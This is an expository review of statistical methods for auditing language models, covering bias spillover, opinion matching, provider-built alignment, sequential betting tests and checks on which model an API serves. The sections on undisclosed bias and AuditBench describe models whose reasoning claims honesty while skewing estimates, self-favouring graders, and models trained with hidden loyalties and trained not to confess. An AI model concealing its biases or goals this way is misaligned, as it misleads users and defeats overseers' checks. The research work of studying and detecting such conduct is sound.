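Paraschou and colleagues describe these losses as bias spilling over from one attribute to another. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of such spillover because a model gets an ambiguous question wrong by naming either person, whether or not the choice fits the stereotype. A model that had only become more likely to name someone would therefore also lose accuracy. That explanation would fit the large gains on questions where naming someone is correct. Part of the overall improvement was also unrelated to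 bias. Mistral 7B often failed to answer in the required format before training, and its share of valid answers to questions about age rose by about 11 points.

### The model against people

An auditor needs a sample of people's answers to test whether a model's opinions resemble those of the public. Counterfactual pairs cannot show this, because a model can give every user the same unrepresentative answer. Matching public opinion is a suitable standard for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but a poor one for questions of fact, since people can be wrong.

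Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 498 survey questions that divide Americans. They told the model to answer as a member of some group, for example as someone from the Northeast, and compared its choices with those of real respondents from that group. The null hypothesis for each question is that the two distributions are equal. If a share $h_j$ of the $n_1$ people and a share $m_j$ of the $n_2$ model answers choose option $j$, and $c_j$ is the option's share of all the answers together, the test statistic equals

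$$T = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} \sum_{j} \frac{(h_j - m_j)^2}{c_j}$$

A permutation test then shuffles the labels "person" and "model" to get the p-value. In every group, the test rejected equality on at least 75% of the questions at the 0.05 level. Rejections were most common on the questions that divided people most.

The 75% depends on both how far the model was from people and the number of answers. An equivalence test with a stated margin would better answer the practical question of whether the model is close enough to people. Hong and colleagues' test also can't distinguish a model that leans the wrong way from one that always gives the majority's answer. The second fault would produce more rejections on divisive questions, which is the pattern they found.

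The paper repeats the analysis with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and gets similar results. This test requires the options to have an order, so if a question's options have none, renumbering them can change the result. Using the test is therefore hard to reconcile with the paper's rejection of another measure, the Wasserstein distance, for assuming that some options are closer together than others.

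A developer can train a model to answer more like a given group, but this may work better for some groups than for others. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four models to each of 13 American demographic groups. For groups they compared with one another, such as Democrats and Republicans, they used the same number of training examples on the same questions. They then measured how often each adapted model preferred its group's most common answer on 265 questions kept out of training.

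The training method that worked best made the models match every group better, but it also widened the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups in every category. Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times to get intervals for the widening. The intervals excluded zero for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans before training, and afterwards that gap was about twice as large. They had also matched men better than women, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up higher.

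The researchers also checked that training had not simply pushed the models towards popular answers. On questions where groups disagreed, models picked their own group's answer 41% of the time after training, up from 29%, and another group's answer 28% of the time, down from 29%. The difference between the two rates was significant under McNemar's test in 16 of 20 combinations of model and demographic category.

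This outcome measure is much more lenient than Hong and colleagues' test. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% on this measure but fail a test of equal distributions on almost every divisive question.

### The model against its peers

Sometimes neither people nor the model itself can provide a standard for judging an answer. If a company's chatbot is evasive about the company, a counterfactual pair might help, but there is no agreed answer to a question such as whether the company handles personal data responsibly. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) instead compares the suspected model with other companies' models. The paper defines proprietary alignment as behaviour that a provider builds into a model to serve the provider's own policies or interests.

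They put the same questions to eight models and used a separate program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. With $N$ questions, $K$ models and $e_i^{(j)}$ as the embedding of model $j$'s answer to question $i$, a model's deviation is its average distance from the others:

$$D(M_j) = \frac{1}{N(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k \ne j} \text{dist}\left(e_i^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\right)$$

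A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, then checks whether the suspect deviates more than the other models. Separately, two language models scored each answer for evasiveness and slanted framing. The test on these scores compares the suspect's median deviation from its peers with that of the other models.

There were three case studies. One put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, through DeepSeek's own service. Another, meant as a control, put 100 questions on sensitive American subjects to the same service. The last put 50 questions about the company Meta to its chatbot, Meta AI. Arbabi and Kerschbaum then repeated the tests with every model in turn as the suspect. The main results of the embedding test were:

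| Questions about | Suspect | Suspect's deviation | Others' deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Meta | Meta AI | 0.052 | 0.027 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| United States | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.033 | 0.027 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| United States | Meta AI | 0.033 | 0.027 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the control case, the embedding test flagged two models that nobody had suspected. The score-based test flagged neither, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum conclude that the embedding test had picked up differences in style.

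These p-values account only for variation between questions. A p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁸ means that the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the others would almost certainly persist if the auditor asked more questions of the same kind. It doesn't mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is unusual among language models. Some model always lies farthest from the rest, and with enough questions the test will flag it, whatever the reason for the gap. To test whether the suspect is unusual among models, the auditor would have to treat each model, rather than each question, as one observation, and with eight models a p-value based on the suspect's rank can't fall below 1/8.

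The scoring test could also miss a substantial bias, because it summarises the scores by their median. A model that evades 40 questions in 100 and answers the other 60 like its peers has a median deviation of zero.

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from comparing two services that run the same model. DeepSeek-R1 did not deviate on Chinese subjects when Amazon hosted it, and Llama 4, the model behind Meta AI, did not deviate on questions about Meta when it ran outside Meta's chatbot. General differences between model families can't explain these contrasts, which suggest that the cause lies in how the companies deploy their models. A deviation does not show what the company intended or which answers are better. Most of the models used for comparison came from Western developers, and the paper acknowledges that a different group could give different results.

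### Bias that a model does not disclose

A user can allow for a model's bias if its output discloses it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied biases that serve preferences a model seems to have acquired in training, and measured how often the model's output disclosed them. In their main task, the user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above some threshold, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the median of the model's answers when the prompt mentions no bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should send the donation to the good cause half the time.

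A single answer can't reveal whether the bet affected it, but the distribution can. Betley and colleagues assume that a fraction $\pi$ of answers are biased and always land on the favoured side, and that the rest behave as they would without the bet. If the favoured side gets a share $p_0$ of the answers without the bet and $p_1$ with it, then

$$p_1 = \pi + (1-\pi)\,p_0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

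If 90% of answers are on the good side, $\pi = (0.9 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8$. The most biased models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a $\pi$ of about 0.8, while GPT-5.6 had a $\pi$ of 0.16.

The figure of 0.8 depends on the mixture model. The data alone imply only that at least 40% of the answers moved from one side to the other. Under the model, half of the biased answers would have landed on the good side anyway, so the biased share is twice as large. A small push on every estimate could also produce the same 90%, and then the answers would not divide cleanly into biased and unbiased.

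Betley and colleagues next compare $\pi$ with the model's reasoning, the text it generates before its final answer. An automated judge sorts the reasoning by whether it admits the bias, mentions the possibility, ignores it or denies it. To be generous to the model, the researchers assume that the biased answers are the ones on the favoured side with the most candid reasoning. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are on the favoured side and 80 are biased. If the reasoning behind those 90 admits the bias in 10 cases, mentions the possibility in 20, ignores it in 25 and denies it in 35, the first three groups can account for only 55 biased answers. At least 25 of the denials must then be false, though nobody can tell which.

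By this measure, much of the bias in Claude models occurred in answers where the model's reasoning said it would give an honest estimate. In that reasoning, the models often revised the estimate several times until it favoured the good cause. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often said in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. The researchers mostly saw summaries of the commercial models' reasoning, although Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning was, if anything, less candid than the summaries.

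A bet about giraffes is artificial, and a model could take it for an attempt at manipulation. Other tasks were closer to ordinary use. In one, users asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was in another AI company. GPT models showed no such favouritism, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

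The grading task has the clearest null hypothesis. The researchers took four answers to each question, all written by the same model, and randomly labelled them as the work of four different models. They then asked coding agents to pick the best answer. Because the labels were random, an unbiased grader would choose each one 25% of the time. On questions about mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, chose the answer labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. On a set of general questions, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed the bias.

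The paper's results don't rank models fairly, and its authors acknowledge this. They developed most of the tasks by testing them on Claude models, and a model may show no bias in a task simply because it has no preference about the outcome.

### Finding a bias that nobody suspected

All the tests so far require a prior suspicion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator can do without one. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and ended with ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

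The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The most effective extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text rather than as a chat. With this tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it. The tool helped much less when they had trained the model on example conversations.

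The choice of prompts also affected which behaviours the investigator found. When given the results of Petri, the automated auditing tool mentioned earlier, the investigator found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. However, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

These success rates are not the power of a test, because the false alarm rate was not controlled. All 56 models had something to find, and an investigator who has to make ten guesses will also make ten about a model with nothing to find. An auditor should therefore treat the guesses as hypotheses and test them on new prompts. With ten hypotheses, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005, so the 0.0055 in the worked example would be slightly too large.

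Even a careful test covers only the kinds of prompts that the auditor sampled. Suppose a model favours one nationality only when a prompt mentions a particular trade dispute, and one request in a thousand does. A random sample of 400 pairs will probably contain no such request. If the model treats both prompts the same in every other pair, the exact form of McNemar's test needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to reject at a level of 0.05. The auditor would need about 6,000 random pairs to expect six that mention the dispute, unless they had a reason to write prompts about it.

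## Testing whether a model's behaviour has changed

The Monday and Friday test compared counts of yes and no answers. Most answers are longer, and two can differ in wording but give the same advice, so an auditor comparing free text has to decide which differences matter. The auditor also has to choose whether to collect a fixed number of answers or check the results as answers arrive. The auditor faces both choices whether the change is a new prompt wording, further training (fine-tuning) or an unexplained update.

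### Comparing a fixed number of answers

Rauba and colleagues' distribution-based perturbation analysis compares answers by meaning. The auditor samples $k$ answers before the change and $k$ after it, and converts each to an embedding. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

The auditor then collects two sets of similarities. $P_0$ contains the similarity of every pair of "before" answers, which shows how much the answers vary anyway. $P_1$ contains the similarity of every "before" answer to every "after" answer. If the change had no effect, the two sets have the same distribution. The effect size $\omega$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

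$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

where $D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_s P(s) \log \frac{P(s)}{M(s)}$. It is 0 if the sets are identical and grows as they separate. A permutation test on the $2k$ answers then gives the p-value, with no further calls to the model.

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to take on a role, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to change them. The first two columns of results below use their usual embedding model, Ada. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with another embedding model, Jasper. The repeat also reports Ada figures, which match the main experiment's figures for GPT-3.5, so it seems to have used the same GPT-3.5 answers.

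| Role | GPT-4, Ada | GPT-3.5, Ada | GPT-3.5, Jasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 (p < 0.001) |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 (p < 0.001) |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.04 (p < 0.001) |
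| Conference reviewer | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.14 (p < 0.001) |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.48 (p < 0.001) |

With Ada, no medical role had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while five of the eight results for other roles were significant. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, showed this pattern more clearly than GPT-4: no medical role had a significant effect, and three other roles did. This conflicts with Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that large models are robust and that smaller ones show no such pattern.

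They also held the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only two models differed significantly. The rest are unlikely to answer exactly as GPT-4 does, so the test probably had low power at that sample size. Long prompts may also reduce power, since none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens.

### How the embedding affects the result

The table's last column undermines the conclusion about medical roles. All eight roles had a significant effect with Jasper, as they did with the two other alternative embeddings. The results also depend on the distance measure. In a further comparison using Ada, the Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged two roles, while three versions of the energy distance flagged all eight.

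These results are consistent with one another. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of answers are identical, and adding "Act as a doctor" to a prompt almost certainly changes the distribution a little, which a more sensitive statistic will detect. A non-significant result therefore means only that this embedding and this sample didn't reveal a change, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge.

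Effect sizes are also hard to compare across embeddings. An $\omega$ of 0.03 was significant with Jasper, but an $\omega$ of 0.27 was not significant with Ada. Like the unsigned bias in PowerBench, $\omega$ is above zero by chance even when nothing has changed. The auditor should choose the embedding in advance and compare the observed $\omega$ with the average $\omega$ over the shuffles.

The method misses some changes even with a perfect embedding. Suppose a model says yes half the time before an update and always says yes afterwards. Two "before" answers match half the time, and so do a "before" answer and an "after" answer. $P_0$ and $P_1$ therefore have the same distribution, and a test at the 0.05 level rejects only about one time in five, however many answers the auditor collects. Comparing the counts of yeses instead, 10 in 20 against 20 in 20, would give a p-value of about 0.0004.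 The method can detect this change if the statistic also uses the similarities among the "after" answers.

In October 2024, *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues) described a way to audit language models with frequentist hypothesis testing, meaning tests with a controlled error rate over repeated samples. The cancer registry audit by Gondara and colleagues also dates from 2024. Rauba and colleagues are therefore incorrect to call their 2025 paper the first to audit language models this way, though it may still be the first to test the effect of an arbitrary change to a single prompt.

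### Testing by betting

A permutation test suits an auditor who compares two versions once. An auditor who monitors a service for months needs an e-process, which allows repeated checking. The usual way to build one is to bet against the null hypothesis.

Suppose an auditor suspects that an update has made a model ruder. In each round, the auditor sends a new prompt to both versions, and a judge who doesn't know which version wrote which answer picks the ruder one. If the update changed nothing, the judge picks the new version's answer with probability 1/2. This is true even of a poor judge, so the judge's mistakes can reduce the test's power but can't cause extra false alarms.

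The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction of it in each round that the judge will pick the new version. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, write the wealth after round $t$ as

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1 + \lambda_t Z_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ is 1 if the judge picks the new version and −1 otherwise, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which the auditor must choose before seeing $Z_t$. With a stake of 0.4, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. Under the null hypothesis the average of these factors is 1, so the expected wealth after the next round equals the current wealth:

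$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{past}] = W_{t-1}\,(1 + \lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}[Z_t \mid \text{past}]) = W_{t-1}$$

Since the wealth starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1 after every round. This holds for any stake chosen before the round, so the auditor may vary the stake in response to earlier results. The auditor also cannot raise the expected wealth above 1 by choosing when to stop.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test:

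$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose that the null hypothesis is true and that the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected final wealth is at least $20q$, because wealth is never negative. But the expected final wealth can't exceed 1, so $q$ is at most 1/20, however long the auditor keeps betting.

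Suppose the judge picks the new version 15 times and the old version 4 times. The wealth is then

$$1.4^{15} \times 0.6^{4} \approx 155.6 \times 0.130 \approx 20.2$$

This is just above 20, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Nine wins in a row would also have been enough. The test requires more wins because it lets the auditor stop at any time. An auditor who had fixed the number of rounds at 19 in advance could have used an ordinary one-sided test, which would have needed only 14.

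The stake affects the power of the test. If the judge picks the new version 70% of the time, 0.4 is the best constant stake, and the wealth takes a little under 40 rounds on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 55%, the wealth tends to shrink at this stake even though the null hypothesis is false, because the wins are too few to make up for the losses. A stake of 0.1 would be better. Since the auditor doesn't know the true rate, practical methods set the stake using the results so far.

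### The behavioural shift test

Richter and colleagues use this approach to detect changes in a measurable behaviour such as toxicity. Another program scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a small neural network $\varphi$ learns how to bet on the scores. The test repeats these steps:

1. Send a new prompt to the old and new models, and score their answers as $b_t$ and $b'_t$.
2. Multiply the wealth by a factor based on these scores, using the network trained on earlier rounds:

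$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \varphi_{t-1}(b_t) - \varphi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

3. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, report a change and stop.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far, to make the wealth grow as fast as possible.

The network's output always lies between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the wealth positive. The network can learn to bet on any difference between the two distributions, including a change in the share of extremely toxic answers that a comparison of average scores could miss.

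The tolerance $\epsilon$ lets the auditor ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the old and new distributions of scores as the largest average gap, $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(b) - \varphi(b')]$, that any network of the chosen kind could produce. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most $\epsilon$. Under this hypothesis, the expected factor in each round is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never more than 1. Their proof wrongly treats the current wealth and the next factor as independent, when both depend on the earlier data used to train the network. The guarantee still holds because the expected factor is at most 1 whatever happened earlier.

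With $\epsilon = 0$, the researchers tested whether they could detect the removal of safety training. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs, and they needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. Each prompt requires an answer from both models, so an auditor who expects to lose access to the old version should save its answers beforehand.

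Each original model was compared with itself to measure false alarms. The betting test raised one false alarm in 24 runs for Llama and none for the other two models. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test run after every batch of 25 prompts, which is invalid because of the repeated checks, raised two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models and none for the third. There were too few false alarms to show that one method is better, so the argument for the betting test depends on the proof.

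#### Choosing the tolerance

The distance has no natural unit, so Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring changes they considered acceptable. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, such as its temperature, moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. They used this as the tolerance and tested five versions of the model they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as converting text to code. The test flagged all five in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. The most toxic version, trained on tasks that included converting code to text and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

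An audit's result can depend heavily on the reference change, as two translation audits show. The researchers used the effect of adding example translations to the prompt as the tolerance, then compared Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the examples raised Llama's average score from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. For larger models, the examples raised Llama's score much more, from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya scored 0.123, over 50% higher than Llama without examples, but the test found no change beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

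The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the more heavily altered Llama versions, the estimate was still rising when the researchers ran out of data. The true distance between two acceptable versions may therefore be larger than the auditor's estimate, in which case a tolerance based on that estimate would be stricter than intended.

The test can miss changes for two other reasons. It is not designed to find rare behaviours such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. It also pools the scores from all prompts, so if an update makes a model more toxic about politics and less toxic about sport by the same amount, the overall distribution may not change.

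### Choosing the next prompt from earlier results

An auditor who finds a few bad answers about politics will want to ask more questions about politics. Whether this is allowed depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the update changed nothing for any prompt, the auditor may choose each prompt however they like, because the bet is fair for every prompt. But the null hypothesis of Richter and colleagues concerns the average over a stream of prompts, so an auditor who concentrated on politics in the example above would probably reject it even though it was true.

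Zhou and colleagues designed a test for auditors who choose cases in this way. It is meant to find weaknesses in a single model, not to compare two versions. The null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy is at least some threshold, such as 85%, in every subgroup of cases that makes up at least a given share of the population, such as 5%. In each round the auditor uses earlier results to pick a subgroup, draws a random case from it and checks the model's answer.

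Suppose the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is only 70%. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82. If the true accuracy is 85%, the expected factor is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 1, and it is lower at higher accuracies. Five wrong answers and two right ones bring the wealth to 21.7, which is enough to reject. The auditor can change subgroups after every answer without affecting the false alarm rate.

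However, the auditor must draw each case at random from the chosen subgroup. A model that is 90% accurate in every large subgroup still gets some questions wrong, and an auditor who could pick out those questions would reject a true null hypothesis. The same problem arises when an auditor writes the cases or has a language model generate them. Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure found this way may affect a smaller share of real cases than the audit's definition requires.

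They also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a budget of $m$ cases and stay on it. If the test rejects this claim, the model passes the audit. They prove that no valid test can reject it before case $m$ with a probability above $\alpha$, because until then the results could look the same whether or not the auditor was about to find a weakness. A pass is evidence that the model has no failing subgroup only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one. In simulations with a deliberately weakened model, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the model.

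In a trial on real data, researchers used the method to audit a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across individual categories. The automated auditor learned to sample mostly from the categories with the lowest agreement, without being given the categories in advance.

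### Combining evidence from many streams

An auditor may monitor several behaviours, languages or groups of users at once, with a separate wealth for each. The global null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong in any of these streams. Bharti and colleagues compare four ways of testing it with $k$ streams. The Bonferroni test rejects when the largest wealth reaches $k/\alpha$. The others reject when the average wealth, the product of the wealths, or a balanced combination (half the average plus half the product) reaches $1/\alpha$. With ten streams and a level of 0.05, the results might be:

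| Wealth in the ten streams | Largest (needs 200) | Average (needs 20) | Product (needs 20) | Balanced (needs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 250, nine at 0.5 | 250 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Four at 3, six at 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 81 | 41.4 |

The average and Bonferroni tests work well when the problem affects one stream, and the product test works well when weak evidence is spread over many. The balanced test can be slightly slower than the better of the average and product tests, because the value of that better test may have to climb as high as 40, instead of 20, before the balanced test rejects. In simulations with 250 streams, the product test had not rejected after 1,000 rounds when about 1% of the streams had a problem. When 75% did, the product and balanced tests typically rejected within 50 rounds, sooner than the average and Bonferroni tests. Bharti and colleagues also tried the methods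 on a medical image classifier, with similar results, but not on language models.

Dependence between streams can make the product invalid. Suppose two streams are copies of each other and the auditor stakes 0.4 of the wealth in each. The product of their wealths is multiplied by 1.4² = 1.96 after a win and by 0.6² = 0.36 after a loss. These average 1.16, so the expected product grows by 16% per round even when the null hypothesis is true. Toxicity and politeness scores that come from the same answers are likely to be dependent in this way. The balanced test has the same weakness because it includes the product. The average and the Bonferroni test remain valid under any dependence.

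Richter and colleagues also suggest giving all the scores that come from the same answers to a single betting network. The network bets on their joint distribution, so the scores need not be independent. This version allows only one tolerance for all the behaviours together. An auditor who would accept a large change in politeness but almost none in toxicity still has to run separate tests and correct for multiple testing.

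## Checking which model an API is serving

Most customers use a language model through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to a model on a provider's computers and returns its answers. The provider can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or by passing requests to a cheaper model. It may also add a watermark or a hidden instruction, or misconfigure its software. Customers see only the answers, so they have to work out from samples whether they are getting the model they paid for.

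The choice of test depends on the auditor's access and budget. For each test, the table shows how much of the service's output a single check used in the main experiments. The tests differ in power at these sample sizes.

| What the auditor has | Test | Output per check | Service compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the service and from a trusted copy | Model Equality Testing | 250 answers of 50 tokens | The trusted copy, or its own past |
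| Text from the service and a copy run locally | Rank-based uniformity test | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens | The local copy |
| Log-probabilities from the service | Log-probability tracking | 10 answers of one token | Its own past |
| Text from the service only | Border inputs | 15 answers of one token | Its own past |
| The service's random seed and a copy run locally | Replay with the seed | About 300 tokens | The local copy |

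Comparing a service with its own past can reveal a change, but it can't show that the service ever ran the advertised model.

### Text from both sides

Gao and colleagues base Model Equality Testing on a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the trusted copy, and $w$ and $w'$ are independent answers from the service, then

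$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(w, w') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y, w)$$

averaged over the prompts. Every kernel corresponds to a list of numerical features of a text, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two sides' average features. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the trusted copy answers yes to a question 70% of the time and the service 40% of the time, and let $k$ be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.58, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.46. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18, which is the sum of the squared differences in the probabilities of yes and no, 0.3² + 0.3². The MMD also detects the change from "yes half the time" to "always yes" that Rauba and colleagues' statistic missed, because it includes the similarities among the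 service's own answers.

Exact matches between long answers are too rare to be useful. Gao and colleagues therefore use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" score 2. The kernel compares each position separately, so it can't distinguish a model that outputs "red car" or "blue bus" equally often from one that outputs "red bus" or "blue car" equally often.

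The p-value comes from a permutation test that keeps each answer with its prompt. Gao and colleagues' algorithm omits the 1 that should be added to the count of permuted statistics at least as extreme as the observed one, but with 1,000 permutations and a significance level of 0.05, this raises the false alarm rate only to about 5.1%.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, though its power varied widely between models. It detected 4-bit versions of four Llama models at least 93% of the time, but a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B only 12% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate.

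In the summer of 2024, the study tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, covering four Llama models and nine providers. The test flagged 11 of the endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are now dated because providers change their services often, and one of the nine withdrew its endpoints during the study.

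Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed that it quantised its models, so passing did not mean that a provider was serving the original weights. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. A large MMD does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of coding problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints.

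### A local copy of the model

An auditor who can run the advertised model locally can also use it to score the service's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the service once and to the local copy 100 times. For each token in an answer, the local copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. Predictable answers have low scores.

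If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the distribution that produced the other 100. The 101 scores are then exchangeable, so the service's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when the auditor sorts them. With $m$ local answers, the rank for prompt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i\,\#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the service's answer, $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the local answers and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Under the null hypothesis, $r_i$ is almost exactly uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt. This lets the auditor pool the ranks from prompts of very different difficulty. If the service's model picks unlikely tokens too often, the ranks bunch near 1.

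The Cramér–von Mises statistic compares the $n$ ranks, sorted from smallest to largest, with the evenly spaced values $u_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. If $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest rank, the statistic is

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_{(i)} - u_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Four ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of about 0.61. The critical value at a level of 0.05 is about 0.46 for large samples and slightly lower for small ones, so the auditor would reject the hypothesis that the ranks are uniform.

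Sending each prompt only once also makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise. A provider could spot the same unusual prompt arriving ten times and route those requests to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues instead took their prompts from real conversations. They averaged the test's power over every share of requests going to an altered model, from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD with the same number of requests. Neither test could detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

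Pooled ranks can look uniform even when the service's answers are too predictable for some prompts and too unpredictable for others, so the test can miss these deviations.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Their method sends the letter "x" and requests one token. One arbitrary prompt is often enough to detect a change to the model, because fine-tuning or quantising typically alters all of its weights and so shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt.

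The log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so the auditor repeats the request in two periods and averages the results for each token. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens appeared in total, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

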